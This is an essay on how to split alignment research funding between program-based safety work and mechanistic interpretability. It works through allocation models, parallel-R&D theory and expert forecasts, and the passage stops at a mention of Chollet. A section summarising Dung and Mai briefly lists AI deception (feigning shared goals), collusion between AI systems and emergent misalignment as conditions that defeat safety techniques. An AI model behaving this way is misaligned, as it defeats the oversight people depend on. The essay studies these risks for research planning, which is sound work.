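# Splitting alignment research between program-based AI safety and mechanistic interpretability

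## The two research bets and the case for holding both

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend, and above all to keep very capable systems from causing serious harm. Much of this work depends on how a system is designed, since methods for checking computer code are of little use without readable code, and methods for examining neural networks apply only to systems that contain one. Nobody knows which design the most capable systems will have in ten or twenty years, so anyone who funds or does safety research is betting on a design.

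One bet is that advanced AI will consist of explicit programs that people and machines can check, or that engineers can build it that way. The other is that it will be a large neural network, and that making it safe will require understanding how it works internally. A funder has to divide money and people between the two before anyone knows the outcome.

### One rule, as code and as weights

Program synthesis is the automatic search for a program that meets a specification (a precise statement of what a system must or must not do) or fits a set of examples. An end-to-end neural network learns its behaviour as numerical weights, with no human-readable program. Training repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it.

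Sorting a list is a small enough task to show in both forms. Take the rule "find the smallest number larger than the last one written, write it down, repeat". In Python it needs ten lines:

```python
def sort_list(numbers):
    result, last = [], -1
    while len(result) < len(numbers):
        larger = []
        for n in numbers:
            if n > last:
                larger.append(n)
        last = min(larger)
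        result.append(last)
    return result
```

A programmer can predict where this program fails without running it. If a number occurs twice, the program skips the second copy, runs out of larger numbers and crashes. Negative numbers cause the same crash because the search starts from −1; starting from minus infinity fixes this. For lists of distinct non-negative whole numbers, a short proof shows that the output is correct at any length, and a computer can check the proof. Machine-checked proof that a program or model satisfies a stated specification is called formal verification.

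Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, studied the same rule in a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. Their tiny model had a single layer and two attention heads, the components that set how much each position in the input draws on the others. They trained it on 150,000 lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50. The dimensions they report imply roughly 47,000 weights, and the rule is not written explicitly in any of them.

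The network's weights still contain the rule. Following an earlier analysis by McDougall, the researchers multiplied the weight matrices together into tables with a row and a column for every number. One kind of table shows that after writing a number, the network attends mostly to slightly larger numbers. The other kind shows that attending to a number causes the network to copy it. Together, the tables amount to the ten lines above, with the two heads dividing the range of numbers between them.

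But the network only approximates the rule, fitted to its training data. Large gaps between neighbouring numbers are rare in randomly drawn lists. The average loss (the error measure used in training) was between 0.30 and 0.62 in the parts of the network that handle large gaps, against 0.022 to 0.039 in the parts that handle common ones. A safety researcher can record every internal value of such a network, switch off a head, or retrain it on lists with large gaps, but showing that it sorts every list correctly is much harder. Even at this size there are about 4.6 × 10¹⁶ possible inputs, so tests cover only a sample, and a proof would have to bound the combined effect of all the weights.

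The practical benefit of the readable form is less obvious than the toy case suggests. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) studies transformers constrained so that whatever they learn can be converted into Python. One of them counted how often each number occurs in a list and got every sampled test right. An automatic solver searching for counterexamples then found that the program returned six when given seven copies of the number 4. The code showed that the program counted to seven correctly, but seven was missing from its list of possible answers because no training example had needed it. The researchers added larger counts to the training data and retrained five networks, and all five were right on all 335,922 inputs in the range they checked.

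That last check did not require readable code, since anyone can run an opaque network on every input when there are so few. The code did provide the diagnosis. On a harder task, ranking numbers by how often they occur, the selected baseline got the complete answer right only 16.45% of the time. Lee and colleagues could trace individual mistakes through the code but did not recover the overall algorithm. *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), which introduced the technique, concedes that the learned programs "can still be complicated and non-intuitive".

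One answer to that difficulty is library learning, a form of program synthesis that saves reusable sub-programs from solved tasks and builds later programs out of them. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of the field, treats the DreamCoder system as seminal. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes the system as a cycle of three phases. In the waking phase, it searches for programs that solve a batch of tasks, with a neural network ranking the candidates. In the abstraction phase, it looks for fragments that recur across the solutions and stores them as new functions. In the dreaming phase, it retrains the network, partly on past solutions and partly on random programs assembled from the library.

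In their experiment, DreamCoder built a library of around 20 operations from 109 list tasks, one of which was sorting. It found a sorting program in less than ten minutes. The program used five function calls and amounted to "take the nth largest number, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on". Written out in the starting language, the same program needs 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years to find it. Both versions are code, but only the short one is easy to read. Its reader still has to trust or check "nth largest", which is built from other learned functions.

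### Explaining the network instead

Mechanistic interpretability explains a neural network's behaviour by identifying the internal features and computations that cause it. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for work to count as mechanistic interpretability. It must examine the network's internals, not just its inputs and outputs, and it must support causal claims by intervening on those internals. Urdshals and Urdshals did this in a version of their sorting network by replacing one head's output with its average. Accuracy stayed the same and the loss rose slightly, so they concluded that this head made a small adjustment while the other did the sorting. A correlation between the head's activity and correct answers would have been much weaker evidence. Inspecting large language models by hand is impractical, so researchers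 use automated tools to extract millions of features. Barez and colleagues say the assumption that the resulting understanding makes systems safer is largely untested.

### Three roles for programs

Program-based safety work, meaning safety research that relies on explicit programs, puts them to three quite different uses.

The program can be the AI itself. DreamCoder's sorting function is a small example. A neural network helped to find it, but the finished function runs without the network. If advanced systems were like this, researchers could read and verify the program that acts.

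An AI can also output programs. A neural network typically writes the code, and researchers check the code while the network stays opaque. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo write Python for 62 small tasks from examples of inputs and outputs. They counted a task as solved only if the program was right every time, and GPT-4 Turbo solved 30. Running that test doesn't require understanding the model's weights. Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal to require machine-checkable evidence that an AI's behaviour meets a specification, can use programs in this way.

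A program can also be a description of a neural network. MIPS, the method Michaud and colleagues proposed, starts by training a small recurrent network, which reads its input item by item and carries an internal state forward. It simplifies the weights, sorts the internal states into clusters that stand for whole numbers or bits, and searches for formulas that reproduce the steps between them. It then produces a Python program for what the network learned. MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo had missed, though the researchers had already discarded any task that their networks failed to learn perfectly. *Tracr* (2023) goes in the opposite direction and compiles a human-written program into transformer weights, which gives interpretability researchers a network whose correct explanation they already know.

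A description is useful only if it matches the network, and extraction can produce one that doesn't. Lee and colleagues report that partway through training, when an addition network's internal choices were still mixtures of options, the network got 90.50% of complete answers right, but the program extracted from that checkpoint got only 14.16%.

If neural networks dominate, research on programs as the AI loses most of its direct value, although its proof tools may find other uses. Research on programs as output keeps its value and may become more valuable, because capable networks will write more code that needs checking, but checking that code doesn't show what else the network might do. Research on programs as descriptions needs a network to describe, and in practice belongs with mechanistic interpretability. So a funder who wants protection against a change of architecture gets it from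 research on programs as the AI and hardly at all from research on programs as descriptions, even if both grants have the same label.

### Three outcomes

Here, a design dominates when the most capable systems in wide use have it, since those systems would do the most harm if they failed. The dominant design may be a neural network, in which learned weights do nearly all the computation; a program-based system, whose decisions come from code that people can inspect; or a hybrid, in which a neural network writes, selects or runs explicit programs.

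The hybrid outcome is the broadest and the hardest to define. It includes both DreamCoder, where the network only proposes programs and the chosen program does the task, and a language model that writes a script, runs it and uses the result to choose its next step. Verifying the program covers almost everything DreamCoder's finished function does, but perhaps little of what the language model does. A forecast that hybrids will win is therefore of little use unless the forecaster also specifies where in the system the decisions happen.

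### Krakovna's portfolio argument

The idea of covering several such outcomes at once comes from Victoria Krakovna's *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (2017), an essay published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit she co-founded. Krakovna argued that long-term safety researchers must work without knowing the design, algorithms or objectives of the systems their research is meant for, so different teams should work from different assumptions. Some of the work may turn out useless, but this approach makes it more likely that at least one team is right.

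Krakovna then sorted research groups by their assumptions, mainly how similar they expected future AI to be to current AI. If future systems use algorithms like today's, safety problems and their solutions should carry over to some degree. For example, a future system based on reinforcement learning (training by reward) would presumably find cleverer ways to game its reward than present ones do. Groups that expect similarity tend to run experiments on existing systems, while those that doubt it tend towards theory or alternative designs that might be safe. Krakovna placed industry researchers nearer the high-similarity end than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worked on mathematical foundations. She added, though, that researchers can learn general lessons from experiments on current systems even if future systems differ.

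Another axis was modularity, running from end-to-end systems to systems composed of many separately trained parts. With separate parts, designers can limit what each one is able to do and use some to keep others in check. By her account the researcher Eric Drexler had done most of the safety work at that end, and she wanted more people on it. Her list of relatively neglected assumptions included:

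- medium similarity between current and future algorithms or architectures
- less popular agent algorithms
- modular general AI systems
- more abstract approaches to some safety problems and less abstract ones to others
- a different balance, problem by problem, between specifying a concept directly and learning it from data

The list does not include program synthesis. A modular system can consist entirely of neural networks, so applying the argument to program-based AI is a natural extension of it. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* later made a related call for research on a broader range of system designs, on the ground that landmark early work had needed to concentrate on particular ones.

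The portfolio argument offers little guidance for a budget. It gives a reason to put something into each reasonable assumption that nobody else is exploring, but no way to tell how much, and it relies on the word "reasonable" alone to rule assumptions out. It also leaves out a problem described in Arbital's *A possible stance for AI control research*. Work tied to the most promising current techniques may well become irrelevant if very different ones take over, but work aimed at future systems needs significant extra assumptions about what those systems will look like. Someone preparing for program-based AI has to guess the language, libraries and search method of a system that nobody has built, and could get all of these wrong even if program-based AI does arrive.

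### What a decision needs

Turning the portfolio idea into an actual split requires five quantities. The most obvious is the probability of each outcome, but it is not enough on its own, because extra research may achieve little even in a likely outcome.

A funder also needs to estimate the payoff of each bet in each outcome, including its transfer value, which is what a line of research is still worth if the architecture it was designed for does not win. Because payoffs differ so much across the three roles of programs, a single figure for "program-based work" would hide most of what a funder wants to know.

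Payoff correlation is the degree to which the bets succeed or fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much it can matter using ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. If their failures are independent, all ten fail at once only one time in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together one time in ten, and nine of the techniques add nothing. Dung and Mai conclude that research should often favour a technique with different weaknesses over a more reliable one that shares the weaknesses of the rest. They also see value in keeping methods in reserve in case conditions change. This is close to hedging, which means holding a second bet because it succeeds in situations where the main bet fails.

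Dung and Mai's example concerns protections stacked on one system. For research bets on rival architectures, failures could even be negatively correlated, because the design that makes one bet useless may be the design the other was made for. Other causes of failure would affect both bets. Dung and Mai list unwillingness to accept the "safety tax", the loss of performance or other disadvantage that safety brings. A developer who refuses to accept it may ignore both verified programs and interpretability findings.

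The marginal return is the extra value produced by the next unit of money or labour, not the average so far. A field with an excellent record may have little use for one more researcher, while an unproven field may not yet have run its easiest experiments. The present split matters too, because early units of work usually achieve more than later ones. A one-in-ten chance that program-based systems dominate can therefore justify new money if almost nobody is preparing for it, but might not if a fifth of the field already is.

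## What decision models say about dividing a research budget

Two arguments support splitting a research budget, and they lead to different splits. The first is risk aversion, since a funder who puts everything on one design may end up with nothing. The second is diminishing returns, which matter even to a funder who doesn't mind risk. A field's hundredth grant usually achieves less than its first, so at some point the next grant does more good elsewhere.

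### Risk aversion and diminishing returns

In the 1950s, Harry Markowitz built modern portfolio theory on risk aversion. He assumed that investors want a high average return and low variance, and that they mix assets because the ups and downs partly cancel out. If two independent assets each have an equal chance of doubling an investor's money or losing it all, putting half in each cuts the chance of losing everything from one half to one quarter. The average result stays the same, so an investor who cares only about the average has no reason to split the money.

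The economist Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, applies the idea to public policy with an invented disease called x-pox. Everyone catches it, and it kills anyone who goes untreated. Researchers have two treatments and know that exactly one works, but they have no time to find out which. Giving everyone the same treatment saves either everyone or no one, while giving each treatment to half the population saves exactly half. If the treatments are equally likely to work, the average number of survivors is the same under both policies. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either.

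An alignment funder has less reason to be risk-averse than an investor does. If the goal is to lower the probability of a catastrophe, a grant with a one-in-ten chance of cutting that probability by ten percentage points is worth as much as a grant that is certain to cut it by one point. The case for splitting the budget therefore has to rest mainly on diminishing returns.

In *Areas of endeavour*, an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt derives a rate of diminishing returns from a few assumptions: benefit grows with the logarithm of total spending, so every doubling of spending adds roughly the same amount. He assumes that a field has many separate problems whose difficulties range over several orders of magnitude, with about as many problems at each order. He also assumes that harder problems are no more valuable on average, and that no single discovery is worth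 far more than the rest. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, each order of magnitude takes about ten times as much money as the one before and yields about the same total benefit.

The result doesn't require researchers to choose their problems well. Cotton-Barratt also considered researchers who know nothing and divide their effort equally among all unsolved problems. In a simulated field of 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, the value of the next unit of money fell by a factor of 1.4 as spending rose from 1,000 to 2,000 units. A logarithmic curve predicts a factor of 2. With 200 problems, the simulated factor was 1.9.

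The empirical evidence for logarithmic returns is weaker. In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt notes that the number of newly approved drugs in the United States has grown roughly linearly while resources for drug research have grown exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce that pattern, but so might other changes in the industry. He also doesn't expect the rule to hold at the very beginning or the very end of a field.

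### A worked allocation

This example uses hypothetical numbers to show how the sum works. Usefulness is the value of a line of research in a given outcome, scaled so that it equals 1 in the outcome where the research is most valuable.

| Dominant design | Probability | Usefulness of interpretability | Usefulness of program-based work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.75 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Hybrid | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
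| Program-based | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 |

The expected usefulness of each approach is the sum of its usefulness in each outcome multiplied by that outcome's probability. This is 0.75 + 0.10 + 0.005 = 0.855 for interpretability and 0.075 + 0.16 + 0.05 = 0.285 for program-based work.

If returns are logarithmic, a funder who gives a share *s* of the budget to program-based work and the rest to interpretability should choose *s* to maximise

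0.855 × ln(1 − *s*) + 0.285 × ln(*s*).

At the maximum, moving a little money between the two bets makes no difference, so 0.855/(1 − *s*) must equal 0.285/*s*. That gives *s* = 0.285/(0.855 + 0.285) = 0.25, so program-based work gets 25% of the budget. Each bet's share is proportional to its expected usefulness. This result doesn't depend on risk aversion. If returns didn't diminish, the same funder would put everything into interpretability.

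Program-based work gets about a quarter of the budget mainly because of its transfer value and its usefulness in the hybrid outcome. The 5% chance that program-based AI dominates contributes only 0.05 of the work's 0.285 expected usefulness. If program-based AI turned out to be impossible and its 5% went to the neural outcome, interpretability's expected usefulness would rise to 0.90 and that of program-based work would fall to 0.24, but program-based work would still get about 21% of the budget. If program-based work were useful only when program-based AI dominated, its share would be 5.5%.

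The hybrid outcome alone supplies 0.16, more than half the total. Doubling its probability to 0.40, and lowering that of the neural outcome to match, raises the share of program-based work to 36%. A funder who wants to improve this estimate should therefore focus less on whether program-based AI has a 5% or a 2% chance and more on how much program-based research would help with hybrid systems, which will differ by project. The 0.8 could plausibly fit tools for checking a language model's code, while a faster successor to DreamCoder might merit only a small fraction of it. The 0.1 for transfer to neural networks is just as rough, and only experiments that apply tools from one approach to the other can improve it.

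The shape of the returns curve matters as much as the probabilities. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, tends to treat returns to its grants as logarithmic by default. But in 2021 it used a curve with more slowly diminishing returns for the charity evaluator GiveWell. In both curves, the value of the next unit of spending is proportional to 1/*x*^η, where *x* is the amount already spent. η is 1 for logarithmic returns and was 0.375 for GiveWell.

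In this family, the best shares are proportional to expected usefulness raised to the power 1/η. When η is 0.375, interpretability's three-to-one advantage in the example becomes a funding ratio of almost nineteen to one, and program-based work gets 5% of the budget instead of 25%. When η is 0.5 (square-root returns), program-based work gets 10%. Neither of Open Philanthropy's values comes from data on alignment research, so a funder who accepts every number in the table could still defend any share from 5% to 25%.

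### What the next unit buys

Most funders add a modest sum to what others already spend on a field, so they need to know the value of the next unit of spending in each area. If returns are logarithmic, that value is the area's expected usefulness divided by current spending on it.

If the field currently spends 95 units of money on interpretability and 5 on program-based work, the next unit is worth 0.855/95 = 0.009 in interpretability and 0.285/5 = 0.057 in program-based work, about six times as much. If the current split is 60 to 40, the next unit is worth about 0.014 in interpretability and 0.007 in program-based work. The two values are equal at 75 to 25. The same beliefs about the future can therefore lead to opposite grants depending on current spending, and estimates of that spending depend partly on what counts as program-based work.

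The sixfold advantage also depends on the curve. At η = 0.375 and a split of 95 to 5, the next unit of the budget does about equally well in either area.

Economists who model research have found several reasons why a field might crowd into its leading approach. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, show that competitive markets put too many resources into high-return areas and tackle the good problems too soon. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, find that markets produce too many duplicate discoveries when they reward only the winner and give the winner the entire social benefit.

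Mandler (2011) finds a similar problem even where there is no market. If scientists choose the project with the highest expected value, they may pick slight variations on existing work over new lines that would eventually generate more value. New lines can lead to more spin-off projects, and because they are riskier, a high-value spin-off is more likely. A funder who scores proposals one at a time could make the same mistake.

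These models give a reason to suspect crowding in alignment research but no way to measure it. A field can also be small because informed people looked at its problems and found them unpromising.

### Trying several paths before committing

The allocation above happens once, and the funder never learns anything. Real funders can pay for small projects and then move money based on the results, which makes early spending on a second approach worth more than its direct payoff.

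Nelson worked out the value of this kind of learning in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), written at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. Scherer recounts the example from Nelson's better-known 1961 paper in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011). An air force wants a new fighter aircraft and has several designs to choose from. Building and testing a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The tests have a 0.4 probability of revealing a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise, finishing the aircraft takes another $100 million and 50 months.

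With one prototype, the expected cost is $90 million and the expected time is 58 months. Building two side by side lowers these to $88 million and 50.8 months. A third raises the expected cost to about $91 million but shortens the expected time to about 46 months. Nelson found that three prototypes were best if each month of delay costs $1 million.

Scherer considers building one prototype and starting another only if the first disappoints, an option Nelson left out. Allowing up to three prototypes in sequence lowers the expected cost to $80.4 million, less than any parallel plan, but raises the expected time to 65.7 months. A funder should therefore test approaches one at a time unless it needs results quickly, in which case it should test them together.

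A mixture can do better than either extreme. Scherer considers research projects that each cost $1,000 and have a 1% chance of success, where one success is worth $25,000 a year until year 25. With a single round, the best plan is 108 projects, which gives a 66% chance of at least one success. With two rounds, the plan can include up to 174 projects and reach 83%, because the second round is unnecessary if the first succeeds. A second round raises profits substantially, but further rounds add little. For a grantmaker, this suggests that a programme with one serious review may capture most of the benefit of learning.

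Nelson thought parallel paths made most sense when the advances sought are large, nobody knows which option is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. A small project on program synthesis or interpretability costs little next to training a leading AI model, but it reveals less than Nelson's prototypes, which show whether a design is good. Such a project can usefully show that a verification tool works on short programs, but not which architecture will dominate. By the time that becomes clear, it may be too late to build up a neglected field.

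Early rankings can also be wrong. By Scherer's account, the US authorities initially backed five ways of producing material for an atomic bomb and took four of them into production. In May 1942, each was expected to cost about $100 million. The ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges were among the favourites in December 1941, but plans for a centrifuge production plant were dropped less than a year later. Because the project is a famous success, it is poor evidence of how often parallel programmes waste money, but it shows that experts can fail to pick a winner in advance even when they have strong incentives to do so.

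A funder can sometimes do better by testing the riskier option first, as an example in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) shows. A company wants a cheaper production process and will use only one. The alpha process costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. The omega process costs 20, takes two periods, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. At an interest rate of 10% per period, developing only alpha is worth 55.5 and developing only omega is worth 19.7. Yet the best plan starts with omega and is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha.

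The order matters because a success ends the search. If omega works, the company never pays for alpha, and if it fails, alpha is still available. Weitzman turns this into a general rule by giving each option a reservation price, the guaranteed reward that would make a searcher indifferent between taking it and trying the option. His formula gives about 58 for omega and 56 for alpha. The searcher tries the option with the highest price first and stops when the best result so far exceeds every remaining price. Bad results don't affect the reservation price, since the searcher can ignore them, but a chance of a very good result raises it.

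This argument is about which project to try first. Weitzman notes that alpha is still the more valuable project, since the company would lose more without it. The advantage of starting with omega is also less than 1%. He lists conditions that his rule leaves out, including parallel search, learning about correlated options, risk aversion and a binding deadline, and a funder of alignment research faces at least three of these. The idea that still applies to alignment research is that a long shot can be worth testing early even if it doesn't deserve most of the money.

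*Managing Multiple Research Projects* (Francetich, 2015) models a problem closer to that of rival architectures. In the model, exactly one of two projects can succeed, and a decision maker sees results only from the projects she runs. Running both costs more but can produce more data. Results from one project are also evidence about the other, so a long run of failures in one should raise her confidence in the other. The analogy fits hybrid systems somewhat less well, because both kinds of safety research could succeed there.

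### When one success is enough

In the worked allocation the two bets are almost exact opposites. Across the three outcomes, the correlation between their usefulness scores is −0.98. Yet this number appears nowhere in the sum, because the average of a total equals the total of the averages, however closely the parts are related. Adding up is the right method if each bet's contribution counts in full, for example if interpretability catches some dangerous behaviour and code verification catches other cases. But if either bet could make AI safe on its own, a second success adds nothing, and the funder should look at the probability that at least one succeeds:

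P(A or B) = *p* + *q* − *pq* − *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

Here *p* and *q* are the probabilities that bets A and B succeed, and *r* is the correlation between their successes. The last two terms subtract the probability that both succeed, which *p* + *q* counts twice.

If two bets each have a 0.3 chance of success and are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.51. If they are perfectly correlated, it is 0.30, so the second bet adds nothing. If they are mutually exclusive, it is 0.60. This last case corresponds to a correlation of about −0.43, the lowest possible at these probabilities.

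A method with a low chance of success can therefore be a better addition than one with a higher chance. Suppose a funder already backs a method with a 0.3 chance of success. Adding a second method with the same chance and a correlation of 0.8 with the first raises the probability of at least one success by about 4 percentage points. Adding an independent method with only a 0.1 chance instead raises it by 7 points.

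The same reasoning changes the worked allocation. Suppose a usefulness of 1 means a 30% chance of success, and one success is enough. If the bets are independent within each outcome, adding program-based work to interpretability raises the overall chance of success by about 7 percentage points. If the weaker bet in each outcome succeeds only when the stronger one does, the gain is about 3 points. Transfer to the neural outcome then adds nothing, because interpretability would have succeeded there anyway, and the 5% chance of program-based AI accounts for over 40% of the remaining gain. Shared causes of failure therefore make program-based work less valuable, and more of its remaining value comes from hedging against the arrival of program-based AI.

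How many causes of failure do alignment methods share? Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. For each pair, they argued from the literature whether the technique would be vulnerable. Besides unwillingness to pay the safety tax, their conditions are:

- extreme or sudden gains in AI capability
- deception, where an AI learns early in its development to pretend that it shares human goals
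- collusion between AI systems
- emergent misalignment, where narrow training, for instance on insecure code, causes bad behaviour in many other areas
- hard evaluation, where judging a task is not much easier than doing it
- dangerous generalisation from alignment training to new situations

| Technique | Conditions that may defeat it |
|---|---|
| Training on human ratings | capability gains, deception, emergent misalignment, hard evaluation, generalisation |
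| Training on AI ratings | the same five, and collusion |
| Weak-to-strong training, where a weaker supervisor trains a stronger AI | the same five, and collusion |
| Debate between two AIs before a human judge | capability gains, collusion, emergent misalignment, hard evaluation, generalisation; safety tax unclear |
| Representation engineering, which finds and alters internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty | deception, generalisation |
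| Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | safety tax; capability gains and collusion unclear |
| Iterated amplification, where a human splits tasks among weaker AIs and trains a stronger one on the results | safety tax, generalisation |

Training on AI ratings and weak-to-strong training have identical entries, and training on human ratings differs from them only on collusion. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to the training process the three share. Counting them as three independent protections could therefore greatly understate the chance that they all fail together. Dangerous generalisation threatens every technique except Scientist AI.

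Dung and Mai made these judgements themselves and call their analysis highly exploratory. Some of the judgements are inconsistent within the paper. They describe iterated amplification as prone to deception and collusion in the text, but mark it as prone to neither in their table. For Scientist AI, they treat capability gains as a failure mode in the text but mark them as unclear in the table. These discrepancies don't change the broad pattern among the three training methods, but they probably make fine distinctions between the more unusual techniques unreliable.

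The study offers only a hint about the choice between interpretability and program-based work. None of its techniques uses program synthesis, and the only one based on interpretability is representation engineering, which can steer a network without a full account of its computations. The nearest available comparison is between representation engineering and Scientist AI, which departs from standard training but still uses neural networks. The two have no confirmed weakness in common in the table, which is some reason to expect a low correlation between studying today's networks and designing different systems.

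It doesn't provide a basis for choosing a value of *r*, because the table gives no probabilities for the conditions themselves. Dung and Mai also warn that a proof of safety can rest on a formal definition that is too narrow, a problem that could affect program-based work.

### Objections to splitting

One objection to the logarithmic rule is that it ignores critical mass. A logarithmic curve is steepest at zero, so it makes the first grant to an empty field look enormously valuable. But that grant may pay for one isolated researcher who lacks colleagues, shared tools and students, and who moves to a busier field after two years. The little evidence there is goes against this objection. Cotton-Barratt thinks early returns in a field may be higher than the logarithmic rule implies, and cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors with the total number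 of contributors. The relationship was logarithmic in mature fields and followed a square root in new ones. However, the number of contributors is a doubtful measure of progress, and counting them can't reveal fields that never got going.

Even if the objection is correct, it doesn't support a small grant to program-based work. Suppose the first 10 units of a 100-unit budget achieve nothing in program-based work and logarithmic returns begin after that. With the weights from the worked example, the best positive allocation is those 10 units plus a quarter of the remaining 90, or 32.5. The funder should give either that much or nothing, since a token grant is worse than either. The threshold applies to the whole field, though, so one funder may not have to pay for it alone. Program synthesis and formal verification also have research communities outside AI safety, which have already built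 some of the tools.

The probabilities are guesses, and another objection is that a figure like 25% makes them look more precise than they are. But a funder who refuses to state them still implies something about them by choosing a split. For example, giving program-based work 5% of the budget under logarithmic returns makes sense only if its expected usefulness is one-nineteenth of interpretability's. Writing the numbers down lets other people argue with them and see which ones matter.

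A funder can also choose without assigning probabilities to outcomes. The minimax-regret rule compares each allocation with the one that would have been best had the funder known the outcome, and picks the allocation whose largest shortfall is smallest. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity*, shows that this rule divides people between treatments in a large class of planning problems. In the worked example with logarithmic returns, it gives program-based work 50% of the budget. *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity*, a forum summary of a finance paper by Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal, similarly reports that an even split is approximately best for an investor who wants the highest worst-case expected value when all the options are highly and similarly uncertain.

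Dropping the probabilities therefore strengthens the case for spreading money. But minimax regret treats an outcome with a 5% chance the same as one with a 75% chance, and the result depends on which outcomes the funder lists. A funder with any real evidence about architectures should probably use it, and treat 50% as the allocation for someone with no evidence at all.

The objection from short timelines is harder to answer. If very capable AI arrives within a few years, it will probably resemble today's systems, and research on a different architecture won't be ready in time. In that case, the money should go to research that can help soon.

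One reply is that short timelines make parallel work more important. In the fighter example, the cheapest plan was also the slowest. A funder with three years left can't wait to see whether interpretability falls short before starting to build verification tools, so work on any second approach has to begin now. The chance that at least one approach works also matters more when there is no time for another attempt, and that favours funding approaches with different weaknesses over several versions of the leading method.

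This reply is right about when to start, but it doesn't show that the second bet should be large. Suppose short timelines change the outcome probabilities to 0.90 for neural networks, 0.09 for hybrids and 0.01 for program-based systems. With the original usefulness scores and logarithmic returns, the share for program-based work falls from 25% to about 15%. If the shortage of time also halves that work's usefulness in every outcome, its share falls to about 8%. Someone who expects AI soon is therefore justified in putting most of the budget, but not all of it, into mechanistic interpretability.

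Short timelines also affect which program-based projects are worth funding. In Weitzman's model, an option's reservation price falls the longer it takes to produce results. A new architecture that needs ten years of development is of little use to someone who expects to have only three. Tools for checking the code that language models already write could be useful within that time.

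## Forecasts and benchmark records on which architecture will dominate

The worked allocation used invented probabilities for the three outcomes. To replace them, a funder can look at what experts expect and how each kind of system has performed so far. The expert evidence is easy to misread because most surveys are about whether today's methods will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work people do. An expert can answer no and still be confident that the eventual system will be a neural network.

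### Surveys and forecasts

The most quoted figure comes from a survey of 475 people by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, for its report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). In the survey, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. About 20% of those surveyed were students, 67% were mainly affiliated with academia, and 19% came from corporate research.

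Fortune (2025) presented this result as support for Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a prominent critic of large language models. But "current AI approaches" covers more than language models. The question also does not specify what should replace them, so respondents who want a new kind of neural network give the same answer as those who want a return to logic and explicit rules.

The survey's questions on reasoning are more relevant to a funder. Just over 55% of the respondents answered them, and 61.8% of those thought that human-level reasoning would require at least half of the techniques to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules, logic or programs. That is strong support for hybrids, but it comes from about 160 people, roughly a third of the full sample, who had picked the topic themselves. It is also unclear how they measured "half". If a system does most of its computation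 in a neural network and then checks the answer with a short program, the symbolic share could be 1% by computation or 50% by number of techniques.

These answers are also old for this field. AAAI followed up with a series of video discussions rather than another survey, as described in AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025).

Questions on forecasting sites address architecture more directly. On Metaculus, Barnett posted *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?*, where deep learning means training neural networks with many layers. In a copy of the page from around October 2024, the median of 267 forecasters was 95%. The mean was 84.8%, so a minority must have given much lower numbers. On Manifold, the play-money market *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* gave a transformer a 44% chance in a copy from February 2026.

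If both numbers were right, about half of the total probability would belong to deep-learning systems that aren't transformers. This estimate is rough because the two groups of forecasters answered at different times and under different definitions of AGI. Still, much of the doubt about today's models seems to be about transformers rather than deep learning in general. Neither question separates pure networks from hybrids, because a transformer that writes programs would probably count as a transformer in one question and as deep learning in the other.

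Older interviews show a similar pattern. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, draws on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, with some changes, and four leaned towards something quite different. Only four discussed whether it would be a neural network, and three of them thought it would. David Krueger gave a 60–80% chance that developers would build it primarily from deep learning.

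One of the doubters, Daniel Filan, recalled that many people had once expected general AI to look like AlphaGo, the Go-playing system that was then the most exciting breakthrough, and thought people might be making the same mistake with language models. Two of the seven who expected continuity had a different reason for concentrating on current models: researchers can study them now, unlike a system nobody has invented. That is a good reason to rate interpretability as more useful, but it doesn't make neural networks more likely to dominate, so a funder who raises both estimates because of it is counting the same argument twice.

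### Chollet, LeCun and the case for present methods

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI benchmark, favours program search guided by a neural network, as in DreamCoder. He is pursuing the idea at his company Ndea.

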